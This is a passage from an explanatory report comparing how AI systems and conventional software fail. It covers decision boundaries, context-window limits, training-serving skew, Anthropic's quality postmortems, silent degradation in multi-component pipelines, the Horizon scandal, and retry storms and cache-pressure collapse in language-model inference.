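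The two outages match on all four parts of the test. The trigger in each was a routine update containing a count that the receiving program could not handle, and the mechanism was the program's lack of a safe way to deal with it. Both outages involved crashes. Cloudflare's older version also failed silently, but conventional code caused that failure too. The remedies are similar, since Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. The bot model's learned parameters did not contribute to the outage, so retraining the model would not have helped.

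### Decision boundaries

A learned model also has boundaries that nobody wrote. A classifier calculates a score for each possible label and picks the highest. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie. The fare program has one input, so its boundary is a point on a line, and two tests, one on each side, can check its position. A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so the decision boundary of a model that classifies such photographs is a surface in a space with that many dimensions.

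A simple example shows why a tiny change can cross the surface. Suppose the model multiplies each number *x* in the photograph by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Someone who knows the weights can change every number by a small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the total. The total then falls by ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|), which grows with the number of dimensions. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is one step of brightness out of 255, the total falls by 5.9, which could easily turn "cat" into "not cat", though a person would see no difference. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by about 0.015.

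Szegedy and colleagues found inputs like this for real image classifiers in 2013 and called them adversarial examples. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained them with much the same calculation, arguing that neural networks behave almost like simple weighted sums when the input changes only slightly. Adversarial examples show that a boundary can lie very close to an ordinary photograph. They are little evidence of how often ordinary photographs fall on the wrong side, because someone has to search for the harmful direction.

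Dobslaw and colleagues look for pairs of inputs that are close together but produce outputs that are far apart, such as an original photograph and an adversarial example made from it. Finding one such pair in a conventional program often locates the whole border, but in a classifier it locates only one point on a vast surface. Learned surfaces are curved, and even to locate a flat one, a tester would need 150,528 points.

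Language models have the same problem in a different form. Suppose the rail company replaces its fare program with a chatbot. Testing it with "I am 64", "I am 65" and "I am 66" covers only those three sentences. A customer may instead write "I turn 65 on the day I travel", or mention a husband's age in the same message. All of these messages could resemble the training data. Kuhn and colleagues' method does not help much. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a failure depends on only two of the tokens in a prompt, covering every pair takes at least ten billion tests. Grouping tokens that the model treats alike would reduce the number, but nobody knows what those groups are.

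On the four-part test, the two kinds of failure have similar triggers and symptoms but different mechanisms and remedies. In both, a slight change in the input crosses a boundary, and the customer gets a wrong answer with no error message, as the 65-year-old passenger did. The programmer can change "over 65" to "65 or over" and leave everything else as it was. Training a model on its mistakes moves the boundary in many places at once, so it may correct one answer and spoil another. A safer design for the rail company would have the model extract the passenger's date of birth and conventional code apply the rule. Three tests would then cover the rule again, but they would not cover the extraction.

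### The hard limit of a context window

A language model's context window has a hard limit, like the input limits in older software. Tran and Saparov (2026) note in *GraphNIAH* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accept at most 922,000 input tokens. The seven models in *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, have limits from 130,000 to 1,050,000 tokens.

Conventional code determines whether an input that is too long is rejected with an error or shortened and processed. *LOCA-bench* keeps the most recent tokens and drops the earliest, which in a real service could include the operator's instructions. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its Codex agent a new way to preserve and retrieve earlier material instead of shortening the conversation.

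This failure meets all four parts of the test. A database that cuts surnames to 20 characters loses information in the same way and with as little warning. A tester can send prompts one token below, at, and one token above the limit, then check which part of the text is kept.

### The gradual loss before the limit

Accuracy can fall well before an input reaches the limit. A common test is to hide facts in a long text and ask the model to retrieve them. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) gives results for a version with eight hidden items, and the programmer Simon Willison reports OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra on a similar test. Other tests require more than retrieval. *CorpusQA* (2026) uses questions that draw on a whole collection of documents, and *LongBench Pro* (2026) covers a broad range of realistic tasks. In GraphWalks, a model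 must follow links through a network, and the website Agentpedia gives Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Task | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longer inputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mixed realistic tasks | 74.5 at 8,000 tokens | 71.8 at 256,000 | *LongBench Pro* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Document collections | 80.2 at 128,000 | 50.7 at 1 million | *CorpusQA* |
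| Gemini 3 Pro | Eight hidden items | 77% at 128,000 | 26.3% at 1 million | Buntz |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Links in a network | 91.1 at 256,000 | 79.4 at 1 million | Agentpedia |
| GPT-6 Astra | Eight hidden items | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million | Willison |

Retrieval has improved quickly. On a test of finding eight items hidden in a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra comes close to a perfect score. The best models now lose little accuracy on this task before they reach the hard limit. The loss depends on the task, however. Mythos 5 scored 79.4 when it had to search outwards through a network of a million tokens, but 97.5 on an easier task of the same length.

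Some measurements confuse a gradual decline on longer inputs with the effect of exceeding a model's hard limit. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Extending the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to 1 million lowered overall scores by 24.3% on average, with drops ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. But *ATLAS* removed the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. *LOCA-bench* lists GLM-4.7's limit as 200,000 tokens, so the model never received most of the text in the longest inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer example because its window holds about a million tokens. Its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7.

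Longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than length. *CL-bench* (2026) requires models to learn something new from the prompt. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens and 5–10% of those with 32,000 or more, but the longer contexts also contained more to learn.

Tran and Saparov separated length from difficulty. They gave models the reference lists of recent scientific papers, padded with unrelated text, and asked questions such as whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. Increasing the padding had no statistically significant effect on the two models they tested. GPT-5.6 Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000. That 11-point drop could still be real, because there were at most 100 questions at each length. Longer chains had a clearer effect. With the total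 length fixed at 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored at least 83% on chains of up to 16 papers and 59% on chains of 32. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) also reports that scores fall steeply as tasks get harder, including for GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

These failures are almost always silent. On the longest chains, GPT-5.6 models answered "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question, apparently because they stopped searching too early. In *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on a large set of social media posts fell to around 50%, yet about 95% of its flags were correct, which suggests that it mostly missed cases. Other models invent answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about things absent from the supplied documents. When the context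 grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of made-up answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air, and overall accuracy across 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 points.

Users often cannot tell which limit a conversation has reached. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, June 2026) reported complaints that Gemini chats lost track of earlier material well short of the advertised million tokens. The chat application may have had a lower limit than the model, or the model may have made poor use of the text it did receive. Google could fix the first problem by changing a setting, but the second might require a better model.

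Conventional software rarely has a gradual boundary of this kind. Large inputs usually make a program slower without making its answers worse. A program that adds up millions of rounded amounts can drift from the true total, but an engineer can calculate the largest possible drift in advance. For a language model, the operator has to measure how much accuracy the model loses on the task as inputs get longer, and decide how much loss is acceptable. Distinguishing 95% accuracy from 90% takes about 435 questions at each length, far more than three tests, if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the drop.

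Capping input size, the older remedy, still helps if the operator sets the cap where measured accuracy becomes unacceptable rather than at the advertised limit. But a cap would not have prevented the errors on Tran and Saparov's longest chains, because those prompts were the same length as the ones with shorter chains that were answered correctly. Software can count the tokens in a prompt before the model runs, but it is much harder to count how many reasoning steps the question will need.

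## Why can a fault between components spoil answers without raising an alarm?

Cloudflare's outage was easy to see because the program that received the oversized file had no room for it. Many interface faults are much harder to notice because the data arrives in the right format and size and passes every check on its form. The receiving component then uses the data, even though it no longer means what the component's designers assumed.

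### Features computed in two places

Machine-learning systems are prone to this kind of fault because one set of programs often prepares the training examples and another prepares the live data once the model is in service. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, defines training-serving skew as a difference between a model's performance in training and its performance in use. Skew can arise because the two sets of programs treat data differently, because the data has changed since training, or because the model's outputs influence the data it later receives.

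*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google product that used a model to improve how apps collect customer feedback. One text feature was in lower case in the live data but in camel case, as in "paidPlan", in the training data. The model therefore received values that were not in its training data.

Suppose a model uses a customer's account type to predict whether the customer will answer a survey. It starts from a total of −2 and adds 3 if the account type is "paidPlan". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) then turns the total into a probability. In training, a paying customer has a total of 1 and a probability of 73%. In production, the value arrives as "paidplan", which has no weight, so the total stays at −2 and the probability is 12%. Because 12% is a valid probability, the app raises no error and stops sending surveys to paying customers.

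The team found the real mismatch by comparing the training data with the live data. They then converted the training text to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved.

The same mismatch could break a conventional program, and the same fix would work. But a conventional program that looked up the price of "paidplan" would find no entry, and a careful programmer would make it stop there. Engineers usually build models to keep running when values are missing or unknown, because such values are common in real data.

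Regular retraining can make a fault even harder to notice. Zinkevich writes that if a table feeding a model stops updating, the system adjusts, and its behaviour stays reasonably good while slowly getting worse. Google Play once used a table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. Zinkevich considers silent failures more common in machine learning than in other systems, but this is a practitioner's judgement without a count to support it.

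Teams can test exactly for differences between the two sets of programs by scoring the same example in training and in service. The scores should match, and Zinkevich treats any discrepancy as a probable engineering error. Teams can also prevent many of these differences by saving the features a model receives in service and training the next model on them.

### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

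In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the serving stack (the servers, routers and other software that run a model).

The first fault was in routing. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing unintentionally sent more short requests to these long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The servers accepted these requests and returned worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why the long-context configuration had this effect.

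The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, while other users saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration mistake on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

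The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic computes token probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but the compiler converts some operations to 32 bits for speed. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. In the 16-bit format, both become about 0.4004. If one operation finds a maximum of 0.4010 in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high, the most likely token is discarded.

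In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the difference in precision and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary. This exposed a deeper bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results, which the workaround had been hiding.

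Batch size depends on what other users are doing, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which unrelated operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They still restored the earlier code for both models. They later switched to an exact top-k operation, which is slightly less efficient.

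### Why evaluations and canary releases missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, then releases them to a small canary group. These checks did not stop any of the three faults.

A fault that affects few requests has little effect on an average score. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly when they go to the right server, but only 60% when they go to the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls to 89.76%. To detect that drop, an operator would need to score about 250,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from after. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the drop. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score falls to 85.2%, and about 740 answers from each period are enough.

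Even a large test would miss a routing fault if the test questions went straight to a correctly configured server. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch such faults.

Anthropic reports that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which partly explains why the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting. If a stray character appears halfway through a solution and the model carries on correctly, a benchmark that marks only the final answer will still count the solution as correct.

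A canary release compares a new version with the current one, so it can miss a fault that both share. The routing fault had been in the current version for 24 days when the load-balancing change, which did not touch the model, made it serious. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that change. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on each hardware platform, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

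### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the three causes were in Claude Code and two related products. The API, which other companies' programs use to call the models, was unaffected this time.

The first was a deliberate change. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster replies on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

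The second was a caching bug. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can use it when deciding what to do next. The server also stores its computation on the conversation for reuse, but discards it after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, engineers tried to reduce the computation needed to resume a session idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session.

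The shortened conversation was still valid input, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also prevented the server from reusing its stored computation, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

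In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The limits were 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final answers, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

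### Ordinary causes with unusual symptoms

Four of the six causes are ordinary software faults:

| What went wrong | Kind of cause | What users saw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to long-context servers | Routing error | Worse answers for some users | Corrected routing |
| TPU servers had a wrong setting | Configuration error | Stray characters, syntax errors | Reversed the change |
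| Approximate top-k chose the wrong tokens | Compiler bug | Intermittently poor answers | Earlier code, then an exact operation |
| Harness kept deleting old reasoning | Code bug | Forgetfulness, repetition | Corrected code |
| Default effort was too low for many users | Product decision | Less capable answers | Restored the default |
| Prompt limited the length of replies | Instruction with an unforeseen effect | Worse code | Removed the instruction |

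The lower default effort did what Anthropic intended, so it was not a defect. Customers disagreed with the company about how much quality to give up for speed, as they might with a video service that lowered its default picture quality. The length limits are the least like an older fault. Nobody can tell from an instruction's wording how much it will affect a model's coding, so engineers have to measure the effect. They could show that the limits lowered a score, but they could not trace the lost points to a line of code.

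The four ordinary faults had unusual symptoms because a language model can produce fluent text from damaged input and often makes up for part of the damage. The model seemed less capable to users on some days than on others. On both occasions, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Each of the four faults has a fairly exact test, but an engineer has to know where to apply it. Engineers can check whether a short request reached the right group of servers. The approximate top-k code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so running it on both kinds of chip revealed the error. The missing reasoning was visible in the stored conversation after an idle hour. But all four faults first became visible in the quality of the final answers, for which no comparable test exists.

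Anthropic ended all six problems without training a new model. Because all six involved bad answers, they are stronger evidence than the Microsoft incidents against Murphy and Underwood's view that rebuilding the software around a model achieves little. But both postmortems cover only complaints that Anthropic traced to a particular change, so they would leave out any weakness a model had acquired in training.

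### A study of 150 incidents

In a wider study of faults between components, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. They presented the study, *Compound AI System Reliability*, at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

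The leading example is a pipeline that answered questions from a collection of documents. A retriever searched for relevant documents, and a generator wrote an answer from the results. The retriever compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. When someone rebuilt the document index, the scaling of these lists (their normalisation) changed. About 40% of the retrieved documents were then irrelevant, and the generator wrote confident answers from them. The pipeline's F1 score, which combines how much of the output is correct with how much of the correct material it contains, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for 11 days because the health checks covered only each component's speed, errors and uptime.

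Scaling can matter because many retrievers rank documents by the dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose a question's embedding is (1, 0). A relevant document at (0.9, 0.44) scores 0.9, and a less relevant one at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6. Both documents' embeddings have a length of about 1. If the system stops scaling embeddings and the second document's becomes (1.2, 1.6), that document scores 1.2 and moves to the top. Its embedding points in the same direction as before, and it would pass a format check because it is still a list of two numbers.

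In another incident, a scheduled job began encoding documents with a new embedding model while the old one continued to encode questions. Both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default, so their outputs had the same format. The average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever still returned the usual number of documents. The fault lasted nine days, until a user complained.

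Paul and Nandy classify 51% of the incidents as silent degradation, which took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. They conclude that systems of this kind fail at the boundaries between components rather than within them. The study cannot really test that conclusion, because it included only systems with several AI components and the researchers sorted every failure by the boundary where it began. A weakness inside the generator would have been recorded as a failure at one of its boundaries.

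They also tested five protective measures on an experimental system with six components. They introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had identified, and ran each 100 times with and without each measure.

| Measure | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops waiting for a component after repeated failures and returns a fallback | Failures spread to 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 (89%) |
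| Output quality gate | Checks that documents are relevant and that the answer agrees with them | Caught 73% of silent degradation |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and request limits | Faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
| Semantic validator | Checks that an output makes sense for the task | Caught 81% of the errors in meaning that format checks had passed |
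| Typed interface | Rejects data of the wrong type | 92% fewer integration failures |

A typed interface would not have caught the change of embedding model, because the new lists had the right type. A quality gate probably would have, because the gate in the experiment required an average similarity above 0.62 and the similarity in that incident was 0.41. The gates added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request.

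Systems with at least three of the measures recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. That 71% reduction probably doesn't carry over to silent failures in real services, which took days to detect. Even the systems with only basic monitoring recovered within half an hour, so the experiment left out most of that delay. Paul and Nandy also built the experiment around failures they already knew about. They acknowledge that basic monitoring is a weak baseline and that they used only one system, outside live production.

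Paul and Nandy's workshop slides include the percentages and the 11-day example, but omit how many incidents came from each kind of source, the number of trials and the limits of the experiment. The slides also give 40% as the most that any single measure reduced recovery time, but in the paper 40% is the largest share of failure types that any single measure addresses.

### Silent failures in conventional systems

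Software without AI can also fail silently. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe the same problem in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They define a gray failure as one in which at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitor shows it as healthy. In their experience, gray failures were behind most cloud incidents.

In one case, a bug cut off customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware) from the network. The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is still running. The heartbeats travelled through the host computer instead of the broken connection, so the monitor raised no alarm and the fault went unnoticed until a customer reported it.

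In another case, network switches silently lost some of the data passing through them. The network sends traffic around a switch that stops completely, but not around one that loses data only occasionally. If a request needs replies from *m* servers and each reply passes through one of *n* switches at random, the chance that at least one reply passes through a particular faulty switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 32 switches and 100 replies, this is about 96%, so one slightly faulty switch can delay nearly every request.

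The document pipeline fits the definition of gray failure well, since its users got bad answers while its monitors showed it as healthy. But Azure's customers could tell that something was wrong, because their connections failed or slowed down. Someone who receives a plausible false answer may not notice, and then the failure doesn't meet the definition, because neither the user nor the monitor has detected a problem.

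Conventional hardware can also produce wrong results that look right. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google found processor cores that occasionally miscalculated because of small manufacturing defects. Google and Facebook were each seeing a few of these cores per several thousand machines. The cores otherwise worked normally, and a small change to a program could greatly affect how often they failed, much as unrelated operations affected Anthropic's compiler bug. An engineer can find such a core by checking its results against known correct ones. This works well for arithmetic, which has one right answer, but a language model chooses its text at random, so its output can differ between two runs even on perfect hardware.

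The most harmful example is Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in its branches from late 1999. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that Fujitsu's software made money appear to be missing from branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. The public inquiry found that the authorities had prosecuted and convicted about 1,000 people, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Lloyd reports that compensation had exceeded £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026.

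Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, but Fraser, the High Court judge in the subpostmasters' case, described its calculations as essentially arithmetical in his *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019). Accounting also has a safeguard that most AI systems lack. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction produces two entries that cancel out, so a mistake in one of them unbalances the books and is soon noticed.

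That safeguard does not catch every error. If a program records the same cash sale twice, it makes both entries twice and the books still balance. The mistake shows up only when someone counts the cash and finds less than the amount in the books. Even then, they can't tell from the count whether the program recorded an extra sale or a person took the money.

*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 problems in Horizon. At least five had no effect on branch accounts, but others lasted for years. The Callendar Square bug had effects from 2000 to 2010, and the Dalmellington bug from 2010 to 2015. The inquiry concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office had known that the original version of Horizon was capable of error. Subpostmasters could compare Horizon's figure with the cash in the drawer, but the Post Office treated the difference as their debt. People who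 ask an AI system a question often have nothing independent to compare the answer with, so a similar fault could go unchallenged for longer.

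## Do AI services collapse under load as other online services do?

People notice an overload more easily than a wrong figure in an account, because they can tell when they are waiting. Slow or missing replies look much the same to users of any online service, so the comparison between AI services and others depends on what starts an overload, what keeps it going and what ends it.

### How delay grows with load

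Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a second, and one server can handle μ a second. A new request finds L others in the system on average, and each takes 1/μ seconds, so the new request spends W = (L + 1)/μ seconds there. By Little's law, the average number of requests in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one stays, or L = λW. Putting this into the first equation gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

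If μ is 10 requests a second, the average delay is 0.2 seconds at five requests a second, 1 second at nine, and 10 seconds at 9.9. The 10% increase in traffic from nine to 9.9 makes the delay ten times as long. The formula assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution and that nobody gives up waiting.

A queue like this recovers from a surge on its own. If 100 requests are waiting and arrivals fall back to 9.5 a second, the queue shrinks by half a request a second and clears in about 200 seconds.

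### Overload that outlasts its cause

Real clients do give up, and their software usually tries again. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server with the same capacity of 10 requests a second, which normally received 9.5. Each client waited nine seconds for a reply and then retried, up to three times. For 200 seconds, arrivals rose to 20 a second.

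By the formula, a request normally takes two seconds, so few clients time out. The surge filled the queue to about 100 requests, so the wait rose to about 10 seconds. Clients gave up and resent their requests while the server was still working through the old ones. With four attempts per request, 9.5 requests a second can become 38 attempts a second. Ten minutes after the surge ended, the queue was still full and the server was doing almost no useful work. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to eight a second, the queue emptied quickly.

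This is a retry storm, the best-known kind of metastable failure, which is an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term. Engineers already had many names for particular cases, and Brooker (2021) argues that the paper overstates its novelty, since researchers in fields such as control engineering and operations research have long known of similar problems.

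A system can be vulnerable to this kind of failure for years without failing. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests from memory, the service can handle 3,000. But if the cache is lost, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times its capacity. Operators accept this risk because enough spare capacity to be safe would cost much more.

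Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55%, engineers ended the failure by load shedding, deliberately refusing or dropping some work so the system could finish the rest. That percentage may be somewhat high because the researchers used load shedding as one of the signs of a metastable failure when they chose the incidents.

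### AWS and Southwest Airlines

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers to other companies, had a severe failure of this kind in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when two copies of an address-management program happened to run in an order that deleted every network address for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

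Customers still could not start new virtual machines. A management program keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to confirm it every few minutes, so many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program fell into what AWS calls "congestive collapse": it tried to renew so many leases at once that the work timed out before it finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

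The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied their queues. All the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network updates caused further delays. New virtual machines did not work normally until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. AWS has since said it will limit work in its network-update systems based on queue length and test lease recovery at large scale.

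Southwest Airlines had a comparable collapse in December 2022 with much older technology. Its chief operating officer gave the company's account to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023). A winter storm stopped nearly all of Southwest's flights at Denver and then at Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews begin and end their duties. Crews usually work a three-day series of flights, so a crew that missed its first flight could leave several later flights without a crew.

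Staff had to record each change before the software could reassign anyone. As short-notice cancellations multiplied, staff fell behind, and the software worked from outdated records. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that one program planned aircraft routes with little regard for crews, while another planned the crews separately. Stranded crews spent hours on hold to schedulers, who were tracking people by hand. This manual work added to the calls and delays.

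Watterson stressed that the crew software never stopped working. On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days, which gave it time to move crews and aircraft to where they were needed. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December. Murray put the total at 16,700 cancelled flights and argued that the mass cancellation at first separated even more crews from their aircraft.

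Watterson and Murray disagreed about who was to blame, but they gave similar accounts of how the backlog grew. The case is less clear-cut than the AWS one because the storm moved east and kept disrupting other airports. Murray also noted that other airlines used the same crew-planning product during the storm without difficulty, so how Southwest used it mattered as well as the product itself. Southwest later showed that it had invested over $1 billion in its operations, including major updates to its crew systems, according to an order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025).

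### What is different about language models

AI services also have queues, timeouts and retries, and many of the severe inference incidents at Microsoft were timeouts or shortages of resources such as memory. But requests to a language model vary much more in the computing resources they need than, say, requests to look up a bank balance.

This variation lengthens queues even when the average service time stays the same. The average wait before service is λ × E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), where λ is the number of requests arriving per second, S is the time a request takes to serve, E[S²] is the average of S squared, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Suppose 99 requests in 100 take 0.05 seconds and the other takes 5.05 seconds. The average is still 0.1 seconds, but at five requests a second the average total delay, including service, is about 1.4 seconds instead of 0.2, because short requests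 wait behind long ones. Inference engines reduce this effect by processing many requests together, so the formula is only a rough guide.

The processors are also expensive and scarce. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, could handle 2.78 calls a second when running a fairly small model of seven billion parameters with prompts of about 12,000 tokens. Keeping many such chips idle in case of a surge costs an operator a great deal.

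The largest difference is in caching. An engine first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer (decode). An agent resends its growing conversation with every call. In the coding sessions recorded for *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the median prompt had 25,600 tokens, and about 98% of prompt tokens were repeated from the previous call. The engine reuses its stored computation for the repeated part instead of processing it again.

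If memory runs short, the engine discards the stored computation it has used least recently. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports that, on one AMD chip, a call in the middle of a session needed about 0.15 seconds of prefill when the earlier computation was still in memory and about 2 seconds when it was not. Other users' activity can therefore make the same request need about 13 times as much prefill time.

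### A ten-minute surge

Lu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent on two H100 chips, one to process the input (prefill) and one to generate the reply (decode). New sessions arrived at an average of 3.3 a minute. This load used only about a twelfth of the prefill capacity, and the median wait for the first token of a reply was 0.2 seconds.

They then repeated the run with extra arrivals for ten minutes. The engine recovered within twenty minutes after a 33% increase, but after a 100% increase its performance kept getting worse even after arrivals returned to normal. The median wait for a first token reached about 60 seconds, and the share of prompt tokens that the engine could reuse from its cache fell from 95% to 27%.

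Goodput is the rate of work finished in time to be useful. Here it meant the number of sessions an hour that took no more than four times as long as on an idle engine and produced text at an acceptable speed. Among sessions that arrived in the hour after the surge, goodput was 17 an hour, about 88% lower than the 138 an hour without a surge. The engine still completed 80% as many calls as without the surge, so a count of completed calls would have greatly understated the damage.

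Little's law explains the feedback. At 3.3 arrivals a minute, sessions that last 13 minutes produce an average of 43 active sessions. If slower calls stretch each session to 26 minutes, the average rises to 86, and all their conversations compete for the same cache. The engine discards one conversation's computation to make room for another's, then has to redo it when the first conversation's agent makes its next call. This slows every session further and raises the number of active sessions again.

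Reuse declined slowly until the active conversations added up to roughly twice the size of the cache, then suddenly fell to about 30%. The engine was recomputing 2,500 tokens a second before the larger surge and 28,000 to 35,000 after it, about as many as the prefill chip could process.

A separate experiment tested whether the accumulated sessions were keeping the engine slow. For ten minutes, short sessions arrived at four times the normal rate, which left about 110 sessions active, 65 of them from the burst. When Lu and colleagues ended those 65, service recovered within two minutes. When they let the 65 finish instead, the last took up to 25 more minutes, and by then ordinary sessions had accumulated in their place. An hour after the burst, there were 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions as in a run without a burst.

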